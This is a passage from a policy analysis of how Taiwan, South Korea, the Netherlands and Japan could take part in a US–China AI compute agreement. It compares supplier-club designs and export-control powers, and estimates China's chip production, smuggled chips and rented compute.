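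South Korea's main product, HBM, is less useful by itself. Nobody can train a model on HBM without processors, so if inspectors tracked every processor from TSMC, untracked HBM would mostly help those who could get processors elsewhere. China is the obvious case, because it makes some AI processors of its own. Samsung is another possible source, since it manufactures processors as well as HBM. If South Korea were outside the agreement, it could in principle supply complete AI chips without Taiwan, although in much smaller numbers. It therefore makes sense to start monitoring South Korean plants at about the same time as Taiwanese ones.

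For the Netherlands, the delay is much longer. A country that bought its first EUV machine would have to build a factory around it and learn to run it. Other governments would have years to notice and object, but the leak would last as long as the factory kept running. A country that already has chip factories could use additional DUV machines sooner.

Japan's wafers and photoresist are no use to a country without a chip factory. They are also hard to control because the same materials go into many kinds of chips. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Japan's chipmaking machines are a better target for controls. If the Netherlands stopped selling DUV machines to outsiders and Japan did not, buyers could turn from ASML to Nikon, so the two countries would need to adopt the same rules at the same time.

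This supports the idea that chips and memory matter within months and machines and materials over years, and that the four states need not join at the same time. But Dutch and Japanese export rules would have to be in force by the time a compute agreement became public, even if the two governments joined it much later. Although machines take years to affect the supply of chips, a buyer can order them within weeks. In March 2023 both governments announced controls on chipmaking equipment that took effect only in July (Japan) and September (the Netherlands), and Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile. China's imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and most came from those two countries.

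The schedule for limiting training inside the supplier states is different. If the next developer after the United States and China is about two years behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the four states have about as long as any other country to limit training at home. Export controls abroad could not stop Taiwanese and South Korean companies from buying chips made at home, which sets these two states apart from other countries.

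### What the law in each state already allows

The figures on stockpiling come from a Financial Times analysis cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Allen and Goldston examined whether American allies could legally copy the US controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They found that all four supplier states can restrict exports of particular goods, but that most of their other powers are narrower than the US government's.

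| Kind of control | What it restricts | Powers of the four |
|---|---|---|
| List-based | Exports of named goods, software or technology | All four can add chips and equipment to their lists |
| End-user | Sales to named companies or institutions | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have limited powers; the Netherlands has to use sanctions |
| End-use | Sales of unlisted goods for a given purpose | Mostly limited to military uses and weapons of mass destruction |
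| Services | Work by citizens and companies, such as technical support | Export law covers only weapons of mass destruction |

The Netherlands and Japan have already restricted exports of named goods without a new treaty or statute. The Dutch government relied on an article of the EU's export regulation that lets member states act alone for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment. A government that regarded uncontrolled AI as a threat to public security could probably justify export controls under an AI agreement in the same way.

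None of the four supplier states has a full equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. CSIS illustrates the gaps this leaves with Japan's decision in 2019 to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not prevent. A Dutch or Japanese firm could respond to a compute agreement in the same way. South Korea and Taiwan partly close some of these gaps by restricting transfers of chip technology under laws outside their export control systems.

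Two countries with nearly identical control lists can still let through very different amounts because their licensing practices differ. American officials normally refuse licences to sell controlled chips to China, so the licence requirement works as a ban. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not start from a presumption of denial. Allen and Goldston conclude that missing legal powers explain only part of the difference between American and allied controls, with political will and enforcement also playing a role.

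### Whether national controls could be enough

Someone who favours a US–China agreement first can reply that the four don't need to join a treaty if their own laws already impose the necessary controls. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives reasons to expect them to cooperate. All the main chip-producing states are American allies or partners, and they already take part in export controls because they worry about Chinese capabilities and value their ties to Washington. Belfield doesn't expect them to tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracted chips by leaving them unregulated. They would also have few companies to supervise. The dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas only one company carries out many of the steps in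 making AI chips.

This reply is strong on sales to outsiders, because the four can pass matching lists and agree to refuse the same licences without negotiating with China. But their motives could weaken. Fear of China is a poor reason to enforce an agreement that China helped to write, and companies that lost sales to friendly countries would point that out. Belfield thinks other concerns about AI will supplement the old motives over time, which is plausible but hard to rely on in the first year.

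South Korea or Japan could also pass laws that ban domestic training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners of large clusters to register them. Foreign governments would have to take such a ban partly on trust, but this might be tolerable for a year or two while South Korean and Japanese developers were still behind.

National controls are least adequate for monitoring production. Taiwan's own officials could count the chips at TSMC and publish the totals, which Washington would probably accept. Beijing has much less reason to accept them, especially since most of the chips go to American companies. It would want a say in choosing the inspectors, and Taiwan could admit such inspectors through a side agreement without becoming a member. South Korea could do the same for Samsung and SK hynix.

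Washington and Beijing would therefore do best to secure access to the Taiwanese and South Korean plants before their limit took effect, whatever they decided about membership. If shipments have grown as expected, American designers now receive more than 3.5 million H100-equivalents a month. Without inspectors in the factories, the two governments would have only the companies' own records of where each month's chips went.

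## The case for a club of chip suppliers

The supplier states could form a supplier club by agreeing among themselves, and perhaps with other countries, on whom they sell to and on what conditions. They don't have to wait for the United States and China to ask for access to their factories. The club could start small, because few countries make AI chips or the machines and materials used to make them.

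The proposals for such clubs differ mainly in whom they would refuse to supply. That choice also determines whether a club would be an alternative to a US–China agreement, restraining AI without the consent of one or both powers, or would support such an agreement, for example by blocking sales to those outside it.

| Design | Who would lose access to chips or machines | Relation to a US–China deal |
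|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | States without certified AI regulation | Alternative at first |
| Allied export-control regime | Mainly China | Alternative |
| Middle-power agreement | All non-members, at first including the United States and China | Alternative, meant to push both powers into joining |
| Joint supplier group | All states outside the US–China agreement | Complement |

The chips that suppliers have already delivered limit what a club of suppliers could achieve. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China about 2 million. Even if every supplier stopped selling, both countries could keep training AI models for years with the chips they have. A club can slow the two powers, but only their own governments can limit what companies do with chips on their territory. The club has much more power over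 countries that own few chips.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard. A new International AI Agency would help set the standard and check whether each state met it. Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to states that don't accept the IAEA's safeguards. A state that failed the check could buy chips again once it complied.

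The standard would require companies to notify their government before very large training runs, assess the risks, protect their models against theft and submit to safety tests. Regulators could forbid a run they considered too dangerous, but a certified country could otherwise train models of any size, with no compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft. The extra scrutiny would begin at about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, and Belfield expects that threshold to rise.

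The agreement would also cover far fewer goods. Belfield and colleagues estimate that advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all chips below 7 nanometres and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Unlike the MIRI draft, the agreement would leave most of TSMC's other business alone.

The first of Belfield's four phases is a registry of chips and their owners, much like the one Shavit proposes. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with. The list omits AMD, but the United States and Taiwan could open a useful registry by themselves.

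In the second phase, auditors visit factories, sellers and data centres at random to check that each company still has the chips it is responsible for. Since a frontier training run takes so many chips, Belfield thinks random checks would probably reveal any serious diversion.

The third phase puts controls into the chips. A server could send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. If the chip were further away than its owner claimed, the reply would arrive late. Other features could make large clusters less useful by limiting how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, or could slow a chip down unless it regularly received signed permission. Several governments could share control, so that a large run would start only if all of them approved. Such features would take years to develop and would go only into new chips.

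Members refuse chips to states outside the agency only in the fourth phase, so on its first day the agreement would add little more than record-keeping to existing export controls. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding.

China would probably not be a member of the agency at first. Belfield attributes this to the general hostility between the two powers, China's objections to the American chip controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. China could still qualify for chips later if it offered assurances that others could verify. In Belfield's view, this makes the agreement less antagonistic than the controls of the time, which gave China no way to regain access to advanced chips.

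That comparison is weaker now. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China (Kapoor 2025, *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*). But Hunnicutt (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had not delivered any, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. China has blocked chips it is allowed to buy, so it seems unlikely to rewrite its AI laws to get them, though chips newer than the H200 might tempt it more.

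The Secure Chips Agreement would begin as an alternative to a US–China deal but could eventually lead to one. Belfield also proposes a joint AI project of the United States and its allies. Its last phase would be an agreement with adversaries, who could monitor the project's training runs. This reverses the bilateral-first order, because the allies would organise themselves first and China would come last.

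The main danger in withholding chips is that it gives the excluded country a reason to make its own. Once it can, the club loses its leverage over that country. Belfield replies that existing controls already create this incentive, that smuggling has been small, and that an independent supply chain is years if not decades away. Excluded countries could not rely on a stockpile for long either, because new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. This is true of commercial competition, but old chips remain a safety concern because they can still help train a dangerous model.

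O'Keefe (2024) makes a similar proposal in *Chips for Peace* and is franker about this weakness. Under it, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI, deny chips and cloud computing to states that refused to do the same, and share the benefits of AI with poorer members through cash or cheap access to models. Sharing would partly answer another complaint Belfield anticipates, that the club would divide the world unfairly, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. But if China built an independent chip industry, O'Keefe writes, the arrangement "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The case for either club as an alternative therefore depends on how far behind China's chipmakers are and how long they will stay behind.

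### A new allied export-control regime

Other proposals have the older aim of keeping technology from a rival. Their usual model is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom operated from 1949 to 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and any member can block changes to the list of controlled goods.

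Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export administration, and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University published the fullest design for such a club in the trade journal WorldECR (2022), soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. They wanted a "core group of techno-democracies" to make permanent its recent cooperation against Russia. The group could control goods, buyers and uses for reasons that existing regimes don't cover, such as China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies or the use of commercial products in human rights abuses.

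Wolf and Weinstein would require each member to give its officials the legal power to control sales to named users in particular countries, including China. Members would also have to hire more technical staff and align their licensing decisions. In return, they would remove many restrictions on trade with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to their exports. This would benefit companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, because each could then follow one set of rules. The regime would start modestly, probably with common controls on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes.

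Later the same year, after Washington restricted China's access to chip technology, CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* called for a coalition aimed at China's advanced chip industry. The coalition would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are not members of Wassenaar. Members would warn each other of planned exports and work together on enforcement.

Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* makes a narrower proposal, a "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with chipmaking machines and later extend to the rest of the supply chain. Including Germany makes sense because ASML cannot build an EUV machine without mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Two bills that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced in April 2026 would support the plan. One would require the State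 Department to align controls with allies. The other would extend American law to machines from allies that had not matched US restrictions within 240 days. The Dutch cabinet opposes this extension as an infringement of sovereignty.

None of these three proposals specifies how members would vote. According to the Elcano Royal Institute (2024), all four existing regimes, which cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological, and conventional arms technology, decide by consensus. Six allies would reach consensus more easily than Wassenaar's 42 members, but the Netherlands alone could still block a new control on lithography. Under majority voting, the Dutch might have to restrict their most valuable company because five other governments wanted them to. O'Keefe suggests that allies may want formal procedures partly to restrain the more powerful members, which in practice means the United States.

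A lighter arrangement needs no vote. In CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch describe an American rule from September 2024 that exempts exports from licensing if the destination country has equivalent controls. Each government writes its own law and gets easier trade in return. The rule covered 24 technologies, and nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified for at least some of them. South Korea and Taiwan did not yet qualify. Junusova and Reinsch report that many experts prefer this approach to a new institution, partly because governments have built their laws around Wassenaar's lists and partly because Europeans hesitate to join a body that openly targets China.

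An allied regime would be a poor alternative to a US–China agreement if the goal is to limit compute, because it would leave American companies free to train whatever they liked. It would bind members from the first day only as far as they had already changed their national rules. Members could later use the same lists and licensing offices to enforce an agreement with China. Washington has already gathered some suppliers, without China, in the Pax Silica coalition, and it is unclear whether Beijing would trust such a body to change its purpose.

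The regime might not last even as a way of containing China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's controls spread to more goods because almost any advanced technology has some military use and because American politicians competed to look tough. As the list grew, it became harder to enforce, and allied firms lost more by obeying it. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Frustrated by lax enforcement, the United States applied its own law to allied companies, which caused crises in the alliances. China would be a harder target than the Soviet Union, whose economy made poor use of the technology it obtained.

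Supporters can answer that slowing a rival may be enough. An American defence official estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to a US lead of two to five years in electronics. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites this figure but adds that the CIA soon found the Soviet military catching up faster than expected. A regime that covered only a few machines would also have a shorter list to defend than CoCom did, if its members could keep it short. On the historical record, allied controls can plausibly delay a rival by a few years. That delay would help a government that used it to negotiate a limit, which the controls themselves would not provide.

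### An agreement that starts with middle powers

Under a more radical proposal, middle powers would begin without the United States or China. These are countries such as Japan or Britain that have some influence but cannot compete with the two leaders in frontier AI. They would sign a binding agreement to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, adopt inspection rules like those in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, and then press other countries to accept the rules.

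Members would begin by pressuring all non-members through trade, restricting exports of AI hardware and software to them and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then sanction particular targets, then impose a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off economically. The agreement would tie each step to a red line announced in advance, and all members would act together so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

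None of this would take effect until the members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The supplier states are far from that by themselves. With approximate figures for 2025, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan have

(4.3 + 1.9 + 1.3 + 0.9) ÷ 117 ≈ 7% of world GDP, in trillions of dollars, and

(123 + 52 + 18 + 23) ÷ 8,200 ≈ 2.6% of world population, in millions.

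| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Trigger reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supplier states | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| With the rest of the EU | 24% | 8% | GDP only |
| With the EU and India | 28% | 26% | Yes |

(The GDP shares use market exchange rates. Adjusted for differences in prices, the four and the EU together have only about 20%.)

Even with the EU, the supplier states would need to add about a billion people through new members. India alone would be enough, but without it they would need several of the next most populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. This requirement makes the agreement slow to start and gives India great bargaining power, even though India makes few of the goods that members would withhold.

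The trigger also measures the wrong thing for a club of suppliers. India, Germany, France, Italy, Britain, Brazil, Canada and Mexico could meet both thresholds without any of the four, but they would control none of the main AI chip factories. Germany could stop supplying ASML with mirrors and lasers, but that would take years to reduce chip production. A coalition that included Taiwan and South Korea could cut off most new AI chips within weeks while representing barely 2% of world GDP. Adding a third requirement based on chip production would ensure that the restrictions had some force from the first day.

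If the supplier states joined, they would refuse to sell to their largest customers. American companies would lose most of their new chips, and Chinese companies would lose foreign machines and memory. The agreement's designers hope that both powers would then prefer to join. As the coalition grew, either power could badly weaken the other by joining first and leaving it isolated. The agreement would thus begin as an alternative to a bilateral deal and become a way to force both powers into a wider one.

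Washington would try to prevent this. It could threaten members one at a time or reward the first to leave, and it is doubtful that suppliers that depend on American protection and technology could hold out. The first version of the proposal did not address this problem. Its designers have since suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, and they argue that a government would resist such offers if it believed that superintelligence would leave it at the mercy of the United States or China. This is plausible for a government that firmly believes it, but few governments seem to yet.

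The embargo might also come too late. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was a few years away, they might accept enormous losses to get there first, using the millions of chips they already had. The designers reply that economic pressure would at least slow them and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. *The Closing Window* (2026) offers some general support for such threats, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. This argument is more convincing for the United States and China, which would be giving up a great deal, than for most middle powers, which have little frontier AI to give up. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that they would risk a war.

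The supplier states could also use their leverage to secure access to frontier AI. A plan published by the research organisation Forethought recommends that middle powers keep selling chips to the United States in exchange for guaranteed access on the same commercial terms as American companies. It also recommends that they be ready to sell to China instead if the United States refuses. The plan mentions demanding a pause but notes that the United States might refuse. For South Korea or Japan, an exchange for access would be much less risky than an embargo and would bring immediate benefits. Governments that accepted it would have a strong reason to keep supplying chips.

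### A supplier group with both powers inside

A supplier club could instead carry out the trade side of a US–China agreement. The United States and China would set the compute limit, and the countries that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines, including the two themselves, would agree to sell only to buyers who observed it. No separate, detailed proposal for such a group seems to exist. The closest is the MIRI draft, in which the whole coalition is responsible for exports and production.

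China's membership would close a gap that a club of allies cannot. If China were outside the group, a country refused by TSMC could try to buy from Huawei. The chips Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025 could together complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three weeks. Huawei now sells few chips compared with Nvidia, but a buyer who wants to break the limit needs only a small share of the market.

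A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them remotely. MIRI expects members to check how customers use the chips in the members' monitored clusters. The supplier states can't do this for data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, so the United States and China would also have to do most of the policing of rentals. Chips that outsiders already own would gradually wear out, and the group would refuse to replace them.

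Such a group could also ease the dispute over seats on the Executive Council, which Scher and colleagues want to keep small. The Council would keep control of the thresholds for training runs, while countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea would vote within the group on control lists, reporting rules and the treatment of their own companies. Whether South Korea would accept this instead of a Council seat would depend on how much the thresholds affected its exports.

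The effect of a consensus rule would depend on what happens when members disagree. In Wassenaar, members need consensus to add a good to the control list, so one veto leaves the good uncontrolled. Under the MIRI draft, no sale of chipmaking equipment goes ahead without specific consent, so a veto stops the sale. The MIRI rule is safer for an agreement that cannot tolerate leaks, but it would also let Beijing block a Dutch sale to India, or Washington block a Japanese sale to China, for purely commercial reasons. The group could reduce this risk by requiring members to give a security reason for each refusal and letting the technical body review it.

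On the first day, members could apply matching export lists if they had prepared them in advance, and inspectors could enter the factories if Taiwan and South Korea had already agreed. *The Closing Window* argues that if more countries develop frontier AI, the United States and China may no longer be able simply to bring their allies along, which is another reason to settle this early.

Many officials in Washington would object that the allies began to cooperate on chips to keep them from China. Admitting China would put the target of the controls in the body that administers them. China could also obstruct updates to the club's lists and use the information that members share to gather intelligence, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* says Russia has done in Wassenaar.

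Careful design could limit the damage. Companies could report their sales to the technical body, which would give governments totals and warnings but no customer files or process data. Every equipment sale would need consent, so membership would not entitle China to EUV machines. Beijing would ask why it should help enforce rules that still denied it the best equipment. In return, it would get an independent count of TSMC's output, which no allied regime would offer and which may be worth more to it than a few lithography machines.

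## How much of China's chip supply the supplier states still control

How much a supplier club could demand of China depends on what China can make without it. China would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year to keep up with American companies, and it is unlikely to produce that many before 2030. But it needs only tens of thousands to exceed a compute limit like MIRI's, and Huawei already makes more than that every month. The supplier states can therefore help keep China behind the United States for some years, but only the Chinese government can hold China to such a limit.

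### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026) that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the same year equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

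Even these figures may overstate Huawei's capabilities. Its software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and the Chinese company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. But Huawei is good at connecting many weak chips into one large system. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

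For a compute limit, the number of chips Huawei produces matters more than how its output compares with Nvidia's. Huawei produces 100,000 H100-equivalents about every six weeks. If China signed an agreement and then secretly kept back 5% of Huawei's 2026 output, it would have 44,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, those could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's cap, in under two months. Inspectors at TSMC would see none of these chips if SMIC had made the processors. They would need access to SMIC's factories, which only Beijing can grant. This is a strong reason to include China among the first signatories, and a reason not to treat a supplier club as a substitute for China's consent.

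SMIC could also raise its output without any new machines if more of its chips worked. There seems to be no reliable public figure for its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, but Epoch AI gives an illustration. If 70% of Huawei's phone processors work and each has an area of 1.37 square centimetres, the standard formula

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area)

implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 18% of the large pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, would work (6.65 square centimetres each), but 35% of the smaller pieces in its successor, the 950 (about 4 square centimetres). Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them for this reason. Fewer defects would raise both figures, and no foreign supplier could prevent that.

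### Memory

Huawei is now mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stock in 2026. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production depends heavily on where the memory comes from.

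| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, not HBM | CXMT, China's largest memory maker |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM | Samsung stacks from the stockpile, and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM | CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM | Smuggling |

Chips with foreign HBM make up about a third of the units but about 42% of the computing power, since a 910C equals roughly 0.77 of an H100 and a 950 only half. The estimates for smuggled memory are very uncertain, because Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. The domestic figure may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

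Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also obtained ten times as much foreign HBM, it would produce about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. But legal purchases could be much larger than smuggled ones, so China's output could rise several times over if South Korea let Samsung and SK hynix sell freely.

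Its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives South Korea more influence over Chinese chip production in the next two years than its place in the supply chain might suggest. Washington and Seoul could also offer Beijing HBM in return for inspections at SMIC. The offer would lose value as Chinese memory makers expanded. On optimistic assumptions about their growth, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, close to the entire world stock at the end of 2025. If Washington and Seoul want to bargain with HBM, Washington should involve Seoul before the talks with China end.

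### Lithography

Dutch and Japanese leverage over China should last longer. SMIC has no EUV machines, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density through 2030.

China has started making its own DUV immersion machines, Li (2026) reported in July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. The chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines in 2026, according to a report in The Information that ChinaTechNews.com relayed in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month before Li's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That forecast may still prove right, because *Chinese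 chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. But the early start is a reason to be careful with forecasts that assume China will need a decade.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. James reports that it has a prototype that has not yet made any chips. In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a light source with an output of 15 watts, whereas ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. The company says 90% of the light source is Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production, or between 2029 and 2031. A complete machine also needs mirrors that only Zeiss can make.

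Huawei plans to work around the Dutch monopoly on EUV by stacking layers of processor circuits, which fits more transistors on the same area without finer printing. It plans the first AI chip of this kind for 2030. The method requires machines that bond the layers together, and Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of one important type. Chinese buyers accounted for roughly 27% of Besi's revenue in early 2025 and 45% by the end of that year. Many of the other tools come from Japan and Austria. Most of the bonding equipment is free of export controls.

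As long as the Netherlands and Japan keep their current restrictions, they could join a compute agreement a few years after it began and still have something China wants. Taiwan and South Korea have less time, because their products add to China's compute within months.

### China's compute and America's

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) is the most detailed public count of China's compute. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. The table compares its total with an American figure derived from Epoch AI's data.

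| Compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Early 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | End of 2025 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Early 2026 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Early 2026 |
| China, total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Early 2026 |
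| United States | About 14 million | None published | End of 2025 |

Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on Chinese territory, close to the 2 million implied by the national shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The two counts agree partly because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's sales data. A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for their known work. It also reached 2.8 million, although its author warns that both totals could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

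The United States has about seven or eight times as much compute on its territory as China, and its lead is growing. If it receives 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, the same share it has received of all compute since 2022, it will gain about 17 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia alone, fifteen times what China makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

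TSMC made at least half of the compute in China, because it makes the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought or smuggled. The true share is higher, since many of Huawei's 910C chips reportedly contain TSMC processors too. Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through the company Sophgo. But TSMC can't take any of these chips back, so having made them gives Taiwan little power over what China already owns.

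Such wide ranges would complicate verification. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone exceeds a million H100-equivalents, so if China declared its chips at the start of an agreement, Washington could not tell from public evidence whether the declaration left out a million H100-equivalents. Sales records from Nvidia and TSMC would help verify the legal purchases, but inspectors would have to search for the rest inside China, with Beijing's cooperation.

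### Licensed sales

In January 2026, Washington began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by July it had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips (Stan gives 75,000), but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

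Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

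An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the H200s in Hong Kong have almost a third as much computing power as all of mainland China had at the end of 2025. Beijing could allow them into the mainland at any time. A compute agreement would need to count them on the first day, so declarations would have to cover Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

TSMC made Nvidia's H200 chips, but Taiwan seems to have had no say in where they went. Nvidia had to send them through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Washington then decided who could buy them, and Beijing decided whether they could enter China. The two powers already control sales of American-designed chips to China without the supplier states, which supports the case for starting with a US–China agreement.

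Beijing held the chips back to reduce China's dependence on American technology. This is another reason to doubt that a club such as Belfield's could win concessions by offering chips. Chinese companies seem to have different priorities from Beijing, since some smuggle chips in or rent them abroad.

### Smuggling and rented compute

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends the distributions from two methods, so it is not a simple average of their results. The first method starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to their declared buyers. It then adjusts for false allegations and for undetected cases, with a central guess that investigators discover a quarter of the trade,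 and gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the amount each seems to sell, and gives about 700,000.

Trade statistics support the claim that the flow of smuggled chips is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of more than $3 billion in smuggled chips, though trade records can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

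The smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock, so a diversion of one chip in a hundred is realistic. Most of the largest known cases involve server companies and data centres that bought chips and passed them on, usually in Southeast Asia. Inspectors at TSMC would have counted these chips correctly as they left the factory but lost track of them later. An agreement would therefore need a record of every later owner and the cooperation of countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which none of the four supplier states can provide.

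China could do more than any supplier state to stop the trade in smuggled chips, because reselling them is legal there today. If Beijing joined an agreement, it could ban the resale and prosecute the sellers. It would have little reason to do so while supplier states were trying to keep chips away from it.

Rented compute is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents is based mostly on data centres in Southeast Asia, including a large one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, depending on how much of the American cloud companies' capacity other customers use. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because signals between China and the data centres are delayed. This objection seems weak because a training run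 depends mainly on fast links among the chips inside a site.

In early 2026, American law generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres abroad, although Washington issued a new rule on such data centres in November. American companies own much of this hardware, so Washington can require them to report their customers or cut off Chinese ones. Inspectors would need permission from the host governments, so those governments should be early candidates for an agreement, even though their countries make few of the chips.

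### What a fixed cap permits after three years

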